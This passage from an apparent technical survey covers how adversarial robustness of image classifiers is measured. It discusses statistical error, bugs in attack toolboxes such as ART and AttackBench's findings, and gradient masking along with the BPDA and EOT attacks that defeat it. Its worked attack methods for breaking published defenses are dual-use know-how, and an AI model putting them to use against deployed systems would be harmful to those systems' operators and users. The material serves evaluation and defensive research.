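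Building a robust network is probably harder than attacking one. The developer has to find parameters for which every allowed change fails, and checking even one choice of parameters means solving the attacker's problem. Marro and Lombardi proved that the developer's task is complete for the complexity class $\Sigma_2^P$, even when the network has to be robust on only one image. Researchers believe that such problems would remain hard for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defenses, though they acknowledge that their theorems formally cover only the worst case.

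The NP-completeness theorems show that some networks are hard to analyse. The proofs construct those networks from logic puzzles and don't address whether training would ever produce them, so a particular trained network may not be hard to analyse. Many undefended image classifiers fail against a single FGSM step, so a developer can't rely on NP-completeness for protection. Some networks are also easier to verify than the worst case suggests. Katz and colleagues tested their program, Reluplex, on networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each, which gives about $10^{90}$ on-off patterns. For one input, Reluplex found an adversarial example at a distance of 0.05 in 24 seconds and took about ten minutes to prove that none existed within 0.025. Unlike a failed attack, such a proof, called a certificate, puts a lower limit on true robust accuracy.

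### Sampling error and search error

A tester who can't check every change to an image usually can't check every image either. The results therefore also have sampling error, which is much better understood than the error from leaving some changes untested.

Suppose a network still classifies 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen images correctly under an attack. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4/1000}$, or about 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points either way, from 57% to 63%. With 10,000 images, it would extend about 1 point either way. The interval estimates the network's accuracy under the same attack, with the same settings, on a very large number of similar images. The gap between that accuracy and true robust accuracy is search error, which always makes the network look better than it is. Testing more images does not reduce it.

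Sampling error and search error can differ greatly, as they did for Pang and colleagues' network in the 2020 re-evaluation. Its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was 89.48% on 10,000 images, with a sampling error of only about 0.6 points. The search error was the full 89.48 points, because the targeted DLR attack reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

A perfect score is also subject to sampling error. If an attack would succeed on a share *p* of all similar images, the chance that it succeeds on none of 1,000 independently chosen ones is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. If the attack fails on all 1,000 images, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 0.3%. For *n* images the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the "rule of three". Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about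 three million images without a successful attack.

The rule covers only the tester's attack, on images drawn in the same way as the test images. A real attacker can choose the image. At a failure rate of 0.3%, someone who tries 1,000 images has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. The attacker may also start from an image unlike anything in the test set, where the 0.3% rate does not apply.

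A confidence interval can't cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it requires random draws from a fixed population. People design new attacks after studying the defense and keep the ones that succeed. Carlini and colleagues add that researchers have tuned existing attacks, including their default settings, on existing defenses, so there is a good chance that these attacks will work poorly on a new defense.

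### A score that developers try to raise

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave search error a formal definition. Their starting point is the average worst-case loss of a network with parameters θ, which they call its adversarial risk $L(\theta)$. Testers can't compute it in practice, so they report a surrogate $\hat L(\theta, a)$, the average loss under the changes that a particular attack *a* finds. The difference is the network's obscurity to that attack:

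$$\text{obscurity}(\theta,a)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,a).$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, obscurity equals measured robust accuracy minus true robust accuracy. In ordinary testing, the error rate on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the error rate on new data, so it is about as likely to be too high by chance as too low, whereas the surrogate risk is biased downwards.

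Developers can unintentionally make the bias worse by trying many designs and keeping the one that scores best. A defense scores well if the network has few adversarial examples or if the attack has trouble finding them, so this process selects for both.

Uesato and colleagues tested five defenses twice, first with the kind of attack used in earlier evaluations and then with stronger ones. The figures are robust accuracy in percent, under l-infinity budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

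| Defense | Images | Earlier kind of attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which nudges each image towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 75 | about 10 |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36 | about 1 |
| A second network that removes adversarial changes | ImageNet | 75 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47 | just under 47 |

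The earlier attacks on the first four defenses used adversarial examples made for a substitute, such as the undefended network. Such examples may not fool the defended network. Uesato and colleagues instead attacked the complete defended system. Where its gradients were missing or useless, they used the SPSA attack, which estimates the gradient by comparing the network's scores at pairs of nearby images.

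Adversarial training was the exception, since SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Before running the tests, Uesato and colleagues suspected that the first four defenses were hiding adversarial examples from the earlier attacks, but they did not suspect this of adversarial training. Five hand-picked defenses are a small sample, but the results matched these suspicions, which supports the researchers' advice to ask whether an evaluation would have detected adversarial examples if any existed. A tester can often answer that by thinking about how the defense and the attack work, even when nobody can say whether the network is robust.

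### How much a failed search is worth

The same question shows why a passed test can still be good evidence. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an image has an adversarial example within the budget, and the attack finds existing ones with probability *s*. If the attack fails, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{one exists}\mid\text{attack failed})=\frac{0.5\,(1-s)}{0.5\,(1-s)+0.5}=\frac{1-s}{2-s}.$$

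The probability drops from 50% to 9% when *s* = 0.9, but only to 47% when *s* = 0.1, so in the second case the tester learns almost nothing from a pass.

The value of *s* depends on the network as well as the attack. Pang and colleagues' network classified 93.52% of images correctly before any attack, and every one of those images had an adversarial example. The cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy by 4.04 percentage points, so its *s* was about 4%. The targeted DLR attack had an *s* of 100%. Two attacks with *s* = 0.9 that fail independently would both miss an adversarial example 1% of the time, but if they always fail on the same images, the second finds nothing that the first missed.

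Strong attacks also help test for accidental failures. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a capable attacker with full access can't make a system misbehave, that is strong evidence that random variation within the same limits won't either.

On small networks, researchers can measure how much attacks miss. Marro and Lombardi ran six published attacks, plus random noise, on 18 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using about 2,250 images from each dataset. They then used an exact solver to find the smallest change that alters the label. The best change from the attacks was on average 4.1% larger than the true minimum on MNIST and 2.2% larger on CIFAR-10. An error of 2.2% has little effect on a test at 8/255. An image with a true minimum of 7.9/255 would wrongly count as robust, because the attacks would need 8.07/255. An image with a minimum of 7/255 would still be caught. Faster settings, which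 took about eight hours on a single desktop computer, gave similar results, so more computation didn't help much.

These results are encouraging for ordinary networks and fit what Uesato and colleagues found for adversarial training, but they are harder to apply to other networks. The networks tested had at most about 80,000 parameters, and even with standard training, the CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of unaltered images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out the images for which the solver didn't reach an exact answer, about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, and those may be the difficult cases. None of the networks used a defense designed to obstruct the attacks. A large network with a new defense usually has no exact answer to compare against, so the tester has to estimate *s* from how the attacks behave.

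## The software toolboxes and their errors

Most testers take their attacks from an open-source toolbox instead of writing their own, so the value of a failed search also depends on the toolbox's code. An attack may work well as its inventors coded it but badly in another programmer's version. Coding mistakes usually raise measured robust accuracy, because they weaken the search and leave the network unchanged. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of known attacks under the same conditions and found large differences between versions of the same attack.

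### Five toolboxes

CleverHans, the library that Goodfellow and Papernot's post introduced, has more than 20 authors, including those two and Carlini. Rauber, Zimmermann, Bethge and Brendel wrote the 2020 version of Foolbox, which works with PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three software packages for building neural networks. Kim published Torchattacks, which works only with PyTorch, in 2020. Rony and Ben Ayed, who also co-wrote AttackBench, wrote AdvLib (short for Adversarial Library).

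IBM started the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. Besides altered inputs, it covers tampering with training data, stealing a model through queries, and attacks on the privacy of the training data, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. It handles images, tables, audio and video.

No single toolbox has every attack. *AttackBenchLib* (Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues), a software package based on AttackBench, lists Auto-PGD as available in ART, Torchattacks, AdvLib and the inventors' own code, but not in CleverHans or Foolbox. A tester who uses only CleverHans or only Foolbox has to get AutoAttack, which includes Auto-PGD, elsewhere.

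ART was still in use in mid-2026, but development had slowed. The download counter at pepy.tech, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, showed about 28,000 downloads in 30 days in June 2026 and listed the latest version as 1.20.1, from July 2025. The code was last changed in December 2025, according to OpenTrain's *adversarial robustness toolbox v1 0 0*. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a critical vulnerability in versions up to 1.20.1, in a component that loads model files. A malicious file could run its own code on the tester's machine, which is a concern for auditors who receive models from other people.

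There is less evidence for the other toolboxes. Trebiani and colleagues' package can install CleverHans, Foolbox, ART and Torchattacks alongside PyTorch 2.4 or later. This suggests that these four toolboxes still run on fairly recent software, but not that anyone is fixing their bugs. AdvLib is not in Python's standard package index, so users must install it from its code repository.

### One evaluation, step by step

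Suppose a tester runs PGD from ART on a CIFAR-10 network with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. A mistake at any stage of the test can make the network look stronger than it is.

The tester first wraps the network in an ART object that gives every attack the same way to get predictions and gradients. Attacks are generally designed to use the network's raw scores and can be less effective if the network returns probabilities instead. For example, scores of 12, 6 and 2 give a DLR loss of −0.6. Converting them to probabilities gives about 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005, and the loss becomes about −0.998. As the network becomes more confident, the loss computed from probabilities approaches −1 and barely responds to changes in the image, so its gradient gives the attack little guidance.

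Testers can also make mistakes with the valid range of pixel values and the preprocessing. If the images are stored as values from 0 to 255 and the tester enters a budget of 8/255, each value can change by only 0.03 of one step. Normalization can cause a less obvious mistake. Many networks expect each pixel value to have a mean subtracted and then to be divided by a constant, say 0.25. If the tester normalizes the images before giving them to ART and leaves the budget at 8/255, the attack can change the original values by only 2/255. In both cases the network still classifies unaltered images correctly, so checking its ordinary accuracy does not reveal the mistake. Putting the normalization inside the wrapped network avoids the second mistake, because the attack then works on ordinary pixel values.

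The tester then chooses the attack and its settings, including the norm, budget, step size, number of steps and number of random starting points. Some combinations of settings can't use the whole budget. For example, ten steps of 0.5/255 from the original image change each pixel value by at most 5/255. If the report states a larger budget, the test covers a smaller threat model than the reported one.

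An attack can find an adversarial example during its run and then lose it. Cinà and colleagues point out that many implementations return the image from the last step, even if an earlier one was better. The attack may have an image that fools the network at step 40 but one that no longer does at step 100, and the tester then records the attack as having failed. The code should save the best image found so far.

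The last step is to recheck the returned images on the original network, outside the toolbox. It also helps to check whether the surviving images changed at all. In AttackBench's main CIFAR-10 runs, Torchattacks' Auto-PGD made one prediction per image and computed no gradients. Its only recorded successes on an undefended network were the 5.2% of images that the network already got wrong, so a tester who counted survivors would have reported a robust accuracy of 94.8%. When Cinà and colleagues ran the images one at a time instead of in batches of 128, the attack tied for the best l-infinity result. They do not explain the difference, and the fault may lie in the benchmark's wrapper.

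### DeepSec and the cost of averaging

The DEEPSEC platform, which Ling and colleagues published in 2019, is an example of how coding errors can affect a whole comparison. It tested 16 attacks against 13 defended models and calculated 12 measures. Carlini responded the same year with *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, which Cinà and colleagues cite for the platform's implementation flaws.

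DEEPSEC's averaging over attacks makes such errors more harmful. Suppose one of 16 attacks should succeed on every image but, because of a bug, succeeds on none. The average robust accuracy rises by 100/16, or about 6 percentage points, even if another attack succeeds on all the same images. If the worst result for each image were used instead, the bug would make no difference as long as another attack succeeded on the images the broken one missed. This method therefore gives some protection against bugs as well as weak attacks, but not if all the attacks share the same faulty wrapper.

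### How AttackBench compares implementations

AttackBench tests the attacks themselves. Cinà and colleagues count 20 attacks, and 102 implementations when each toolbox's version is counted separately. Besides the five toolboxes, they used a sixth, DeepRobust, and the inventors' original code where it was available.

The researchers ran all 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks, using the full test set. One network is undefended, and the other four use different defenses, including one that obstructs gradients. On ImageNet, they used 5,000 images and four networks, and left out implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10. The paper reports 815 experiments, but the runs it lists add up to 650.

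Every attack gets at most 2,000 queries per image. A query is either a forward pass, which computes the network's scores, or a backward pass, which computes a gradient. An ordinary PGD step needs one of each, so 2,000 queries allow 1,000 steps. The benchmark counts the passes with a wrapper around the network. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found, even if the attack returns only its last image. All attacks use their default settings, apart from a few adjustments to fit the query limit.

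Fixed-budget attacks don't minimize the size of the change, so the benchmark adds a search over budgets. Under l-infinity, the search starts at 1/255 and doubles the budget after each failure. Once it has both a failure and a success, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that succeeded. If an image's smallest adversarial change is 5.5/255, the search fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, succeeds at 8/255 and 6/255, then fails at 5/255. It makes ten such attempts within the 2,000 queries.

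The results give a robustness curve for each attack. Cinà and colleagues turn the curve into a score called optimality:

$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_*}.$$

Here ρ is the network's ordinary accuracy, and $A_a$ is the area under the curve for attack *a* from a budget of 0 to ε₀. $A_*$ is the same area computed from the smallest change any attack found for each image, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which those changes leave no image correctly classified. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best known result on every image. Subtracting both areas from the rectangle's area, $\rho\varepsilon_0$, makes scores comparable between networks with different ordinary accuracy.

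For example, if a network misclassifies one of five unaltered images, and the smallest known changes that make it misclassify the others are 3, 6, 10 and 20 (in units of 1/255), then its ordinary accuracy is 80%, ε₀ is 20, and the rectangle has an area of 0.8 × 20 = 16. The area under the best curve is the average of the five distances, (0 + 3 + 6 + 10 + 20)/5 = 7.8. An attack that finds changes of 3, 8, 15 and 20 has an area of 9.2, so its optimality is (16 − 9.2)/(16 − 7.8), or 83%. An attack that finds nothing has an area of 16, so its optimality is 0%.

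The score measures distance from the best known result, which may be far from the true minimum. If every attack misses the same weakness, they can all score well. Readers also need the success rates to interpret the published scores. Torchattacks' Auto-PGD, which did nothing in the main runs, should score 0% by the formula, but the results tables give it 56% to 71%. The calculation probably mishandles images on which an attack fails.

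On CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity norm, the original code for targeted Auto-PGD ranked first, with an average optimality of 97.6% over the five networks. Untargeted Auto-PGD scored 97.5%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, which is a reason to combine several attacks. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size, which is consistent with Croce and Hein's argument for Auto-PGD.

An average can hide an attack's near-zero score on one kind of network. The original FAB code averaged about 78% on the CIFAR-10 networks under l-infinity, but it scored between 95% and 98% on four of them and only 0.8% on the one whose defense obstructs gradients. That network uses the same defense as Xiao and colleagues' network, on which FAB had found no failures in the 2020 re-evaluation.

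The best results mostly came from AdvLib, Foolbox or original code, and rarely from ART, CleverHans or DeepRobust. The AttackBench team had an interest in this comparison, because some of its members wrote AdvLib and several of the top-ranked attacks. But their tables also include poor results for AdvLib. Under l2, its version of PGD averages 55% on the CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 83% for Torchattacks' version. No toolbox was reliably the best, so testers should choose an implementation for each attack and norm.

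### Why Auto-PGD scored 26% in ART

The most striking gap is between the original Auto-PGD code and ART's version under the l1 norm, which measures a change by adding up the sizes of the changes to all the values. On CIFAR-10, the original code scored 90.9% and ART's version 26%. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary by Cinà and colleagues, attributes the 90.9% to AdvLib, but the full results list it under the original code. The gap is much smaller under the other norms. The table shows average optimality, in percent, over the five CIFAR-10 networks. Where AttackBench gives no average, the figure comes from its results for the individual networks.

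| Norm | Original code | AdvLib | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 90.9 | 81 | 26 |
| l2 | 92.9 | 91 | 72 |
| l-infinity | 97.5 | 96 | 77.5 |

Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and found that ART starts Auto-PGD from five random points by default, while the other two versions start from one. Five starts at the same budget can take up to five times as many queries. If each start takes 200 queries, an attack with one start per budget can try ten budgets within 2,000 queries, while an attack that always makes five full starts can try only two. ART's version therefore runs out of queries before it has tried enough of the smaller budgets.

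This explanation depends on how the benchmark works. In an ordinary test at 8/255 with no query limit, four extra starts can only increase the number of adversarial examples found, though they take more computing time. The 26% describes ART's default settings when the tester limits the number of queries and searches for the smallest change. It does not imply that ART's Auto-PGD would miss three quarters of the failures in an ordinary test.

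The l-infinity results are consistent with a shortage of queries. On one adversarially trained network, ART's version failed on 11% of images even with no limit on the size of the change, while the original code succeeded on all of them. ART's version computed an average of 611 gradients per image, compared with 915 for the original, because it used more of its queries for predictions.

The query limit may not explain the whole l1 gap, because ART uses five starts under every norm. AttackBench's tables label the original attack "APGD-l1" and ART's version "APGD". APGD-l1 is a variant that Croce and Hein designed for this norm, so part of the gap may come from comparing two different algorithms. Running ART's version with a single start would help separate these causes, but AttackBench reports no such test.

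On ImageNet, AdvLib's Auto-PGD did far better than the original code, scoring 95.9% against 36.2% under l2 and 97% against 39.1% under l-infinity. The gap is probably due to different default losses. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib the DLR loss. Using the inventors' code therefore does not guarantee a strong attack. A test report needs to give the loss, the number of starts and the software version as well as the attack's name.

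There is no sign that ART has changed its default number of starts. NewReleases reproduces the notes for two later releases, 1.19.1 and 1.20.0 (*github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*), and neither lists a change to Auto-PGD. Testers can check the default in their installed version and set the number themselves.

### Crashes and silent errors

AttackBench claims to have found five programming errors, but the paper describes only three:

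- The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack crashes unless its starting points fool the network on every image in the batch.
- Torchattacks' DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, fails on a batch if an image's label number equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's version of FMN, another minimum-norm attack, crashes under l0, the norm that counts how many values changed.

The team also found that some versions of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack calculate two gradients separately when one calculation of their difference would be enough, which uses more of the query budget.

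An error that leaves the program running is easier to miss than a crash and more dangerous, because it can weaken the attack and make the network look robust. According to Trusted-AI's *Releases*, the project's record of changes, ART version 1.14.0 introduced a new cross-entropy loss for Auto-PGD that took the predictions and the correct answers in the wrong order. Version 1.14.1 fixed the error. Anyone who used that loss in 1.14.0 should repeat the test.

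Cinà and colleagues say on the AttackBench website that faulty attack code might have inflated published robustness results. This is plausible, but AttackBench compares attacks and does not identify which published results were affected.

### Auto-ART

Automating the workflow might prevent some of the many mistakes that come from manual choices. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents an open-source program that automates it and includes more than 50 attacks. The program also covers language models, for which separate tools such as garak and PyRIT already exist. Talluri is an independent researcher and the only author, and the test results are self-reported.

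The program starts with quick checks that look for gradient masking and estimate robustness. It then chooses and runs attacks under several norms, compares the results with set thresholds and writes a report. The robustness estimate uses the network's last internal layer, which turns each image into a list of numbers. It compares the average distance between classes, $d_{\text{inter}}$, with the average spread within a class, $d_{\text{intra}}$:

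$$\text{RDI}=\frac{d_{\text{inter}}-d_{\text{intra}}}{d_{\text{inter}}},$$

with negative values set to zero. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) Talluri calculated this for ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. It put 42 of the 45 possible pairs in the same order as their AutoAttack scores. That could make it useful for deciding which networks to test first, but it is no substitute for an attack, because it does not search for adversarial examples.

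The masking check is less convincing. One of its three signals is the average size of the loss gradient, and the program treats a value above 0.1 as suspicious. But a network whose gradients are exactly zero, like the earlier example with scores multiplied by 100, gets a value of 0, so this signal misses it. The program flags masking only when at least two signals indicate it, so both of the others would have to detect this case. Talluri reports a detection rate of 92% on 12 configurations known to mask gradients. The threshold for the gradient signal was chosen to reach that rate on known cases, so the rate is weak evidence of how well the check works on new networks. Talluri acknowledges that the thresholds may need adjusting for other data and models, and that all the tests used CIFAR-10.

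Some of the reported numbers also conflict. The gap between average and worst-case robustness across norms is 23.5 percentage points in the abstract but 11.2 in the results section. AutoAttack's running time is listed as about 360 seconds per network in one passage and 5,420 seconds for the largest network in another. The second figure would make the quick checks about 360 times faster than AutoAttack on that network, but the paper reports a factor of 30.

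The program's overall security score repeats DEEPSEC's averaging problem:

$$S=0.4\cdot\text{accuracy}+0.4\cdot(1-\text{mean attack success rate})+0.2\cdot\text{certified share}.$$

The certified share is the fraction of images with a certificate. A network with 90% ordinary accuracy and no certificates scores 0.36 if the only attack succeeds on every image. Adding two attacks that never succeed lowers the mean success rate to one third and raises the score to 0.63, although the network is just as vulnerable.

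## Models that hide their weaknesses from attacks

A correctly implemented attack can still fail if the network's gradients give it no useful direction. Measured robust accuracy then stays high even though adversarial examples exist within the allowed perturbation size. This is called gradient masking, and it accounted for all of the published robustness of some defenses.

### Three kinds of useless gradient

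Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defense can spoil the gradient:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. A defense may include a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding, or it may run into numerical trouble, as when very large scores make a computer round the gradient to zero.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defense uses random numbers. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next.
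- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, for example a loop that repeatedly cleans up the image. The gradient of a chain is the product of the gradients of its steps. If each of 100 steps multiplies it by 0.8, it shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its size, and if each multiplies it by 1.2, it grows about 80 million times.

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows directly from a defense's design. Training can also produce a network with misleading gradients, even if nobody planned it.

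### Getting past a rounding step

A model with a single input value shows how masking works. The model rounds its input to the nearest 0.1, then answers A if the result is below 0.55 and B otherwise. The input is 0.50, the correct answer is A, and the budget is 0.08, so the attacker can choose any value from 0.42 to 0.58.

Write *g*(*x*) for the rounded input and use *L* = *g*(*x*) − 0.55 as the loss, which is positive when the model answers B. By the chain rule,

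$$\frac{dL}{dx}=\frac{dL}{dg}\cdot\frac{dg}{dx}=1\cdot 0=0.$$

The second factor is zero because a small change to 0.50 leaves the rounded value at 0.5. PGD moves in the direction of the gradient's sign, and a zero gradient has no sign, so the search stays at 0.50 however many steps it takes. The tester records a pass, even though 0.56 is within the budget and rounds to 0.6, which makes the model output B.

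Athalye and colleagues' solution is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real model forwards, including the rounding. When it computes the gradient backwards, it replaces the rounding step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Rounding changes its input very little, so the identity function, *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*, will do. Its derivative is 1, and the gradient becomes 1 · 1 = 1, which tells the attack to increase *x*. With a step size of 0.02, the search goes like this:

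| Step | Input | Rounded | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | −0.05 | A |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.5 | −0.05 | A |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.5 | −0.05 | A |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.05 | B |

Removing the rounding and attacking what is left can produce false successes. Suppose the model switched to B at 0.52 instead of 0.55. Without rounding, 0.53 looks like a success, but the real model rounds it to 0.5 and still answers A. Keeping the real forward pass avoids this problem. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the step in both the forward and backward passes either failed completely or was many times less effective. BPDA usually needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong, and it depends on finding a replacement that resembles the real step.

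### Averaging over random draws

For randomized defenses, Athalye and colleagues use Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If *t* is the random change that the defense makes to the image, the attack maximizes the average loss over all the changes the defense might make. The gradient of that average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(t(x),y)\big].$$

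The attack therefore computes the gradient for several random draws at each step and takes the mean. Suppose that, for one pixel value, the gradient is +3 in 40% of draws and −1 in the other 60%. The mean is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.6, so increasing the value raises the average loss. A single draw has the right sign only 40% of the time, compared with 83% for the mean of ten draws and more than 99% for the mean of 100. If an attack uses too few draws, many of its steps go in the wrong direction.

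If BPDA doesn't work on a defense with a long chain of computations, the attacker needs a different method. When the defense replaces each image with a similar one from a restricted set, the attacker can search that set directly. Images already in the set should pass through the defense unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need a gradient through the whole chain.

### The ICLR 2018 defenses

Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on nine defenses from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They chose the papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. By their count, the new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially under each paper's stated threat model.

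| Defense | Kind of masking | Images | Accuracy under the new attack, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | shattered | ImageNet | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0 |
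| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55 |
| Adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 15 |

Thermometer encoding resembles the rounding example. It turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The 30% is worse than adversarial training achieved without the encoding, probably because the developers trained the network against a weak attack. A warning sign in their own paper was that adversarial examples made for a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack, which should have been stronger,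 left it at 80%.

The random defense enlarges each image to a random size and adds a random border. Its developers tested it with an attack that used a small, fixed set of sizes and borders, which left 32.8% accuracy on images the network had originally classified correctly. They called an attack over many more random choices "computationally impossible". EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs.

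PixelDefend's accuracy under attack fell from a published 46% to 9% when tested with BPDA. Uesato and colleagues had measured about 10% with SPSA, which works quite differently, so the low figure is unlikely to be an artefact of either method.

The other two cases are less clear. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that an image-generating network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, so a perfect version of the defense would let them through. The actual defense finds the closest image only approximately, which disrupted these examples. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time. The detector missed adversarial examples that made an ordinary classifier confidently wrong, so Athalye and colleagues did not need a special attack. Its developers had said they did not intend it as a defense.

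The two defenses without gradient masking both used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not reduce their robustness below the levels claimed. Later studies found, however, that adversarial training does not always prevent masking.

### When one part of the loss misleads the attack

The margin loss, $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$, is the score of the strongest wrong label minus the score of the correct one. An attack can raise the loss by increasing the first score or decreasing the second. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when these two aims conflict and one score has a much larger gradient than the other.

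In a hypothetical example, a network's input is a single value, now 0, which the attacker may move by up to 2 in either direction. The correct label scores 5 and its rival scores 2. Increasing the value slightly lowers the correct score quickly and the rival's slowly, so the margin loss rises and the attack keeps moving up. At +2, the scores have levelled off at 3 and 1.5, and the answer is still correct. At −2, they would be 6 and 7, and the network would be wrong. The gradient exists and is accurate, but following it takes the attack to the wrong end of the allowed range.

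Ma and colleagues' Margin Decomposition attack uses only one part of the margin loss for its first 20 steps, then the full loss for the remaining 80. At the next restart, it begins with the other part. In the example, a search that increases only the rival's score moves down from the start and finds the failure.

On six of 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, Margin Decomposition lowered robust accuracy to more than 2 points below the best result from four existing untargeted attacks. The gap to plain PGD was much larger. A network trained by a method called adversarial interpolation scored 73.05% under PGD and 45.07% under Margin Decomposition. This network had the highest published figure among those tested at 8/255 in the 2020 re-evaluation. More computation did not help PGD much. On 1,000 images, 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered accuracy only from 72.48% to 70.70%.

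Ma and colleagues suspected label smoothing, a training technique that moves some of the target probability from the correct label to the others. They trained networks with and without it:

| Network | PGD, % | Margin Decomposition, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary training with label smoothing | 10.86 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 45.32 | 44.70 |
| Adversarial training with label smoothing | 51.15 | 44.54 |

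Adding label smoothing to adversarial training raised accuracy by almost 6 points under PGD but did not raise it under the stronger attack. A developer who tested only with PGD would have reported an improvement.

Testers who already use AutoAttack are less affected, because its targeted attacks often avoid the bad direction. Ma and colleagues also built a set of four attacks that included Margin Decomposition, and the set was never more than 0.4 points better than AutoAttack.

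### Masking by chance in TRADES

TRADES is a common form of adversarial training and a standard baseline for new defenses. It minimizes

$$L_{\text{CE}}(x,y)+\beta\,\max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

where *p*(*x*) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the labels, and KL is a measure of how much two such lists differ. The weight β sets the importance of keeping the answers stable. During training, a gradient attack searches for the δ that changes the probabilities most. The second term can become small because the network is stable, or because the attack has trouble finding a harmful δ.

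The second outcome is gradient masking, and Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that it can depend on chance. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, at a budget of 8/255. Two runs with identical settings and different random seeds gave these results:

| Run | No attack, % | PGD, 10 steps, % | Square Attack, % | AutoAttack, % |
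|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Masked | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The masked network scores higher than the other on unaltered images and under PGD, but it is only about half as robust. A developer who trained both and chose by PGD score would have kept the less robust one. Developers often select networks this way, and Li and colleagues used PGD to pick the best version from each run.

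To see how often this happens, they repeated the training ten times for each combination of settings. They counted a network as masked if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points above its accuracy under the Square Attack. At β = 1, all 30 runs were masked. At β = 3, masking depended on the batch size, the number of images the network processes before each update. It occurred in all ten runs with batches of 128, in seven with 256 and in none with 512. At β = 6, it occurred in one run out of 30. Masking was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where it occurred in one run out of 18. These counts are minimums because they miss masked networks that also resist the Square Attack.

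Li and colleagues think the network adapts too closely to the attack used in training. In one masked run, it briefly classified training images altered by the attack better than unaltered ones. As a remedy, they monitor how well the attack converges and, when it converges poorly, add random noise to the first ten batches of the next round of training. Unlike a better attack, this made the networks themselves more robust. On the seeds that had produced masking, the average AutoAttack result rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% of regular runs.

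### Diffusion purification and its wrong gradients

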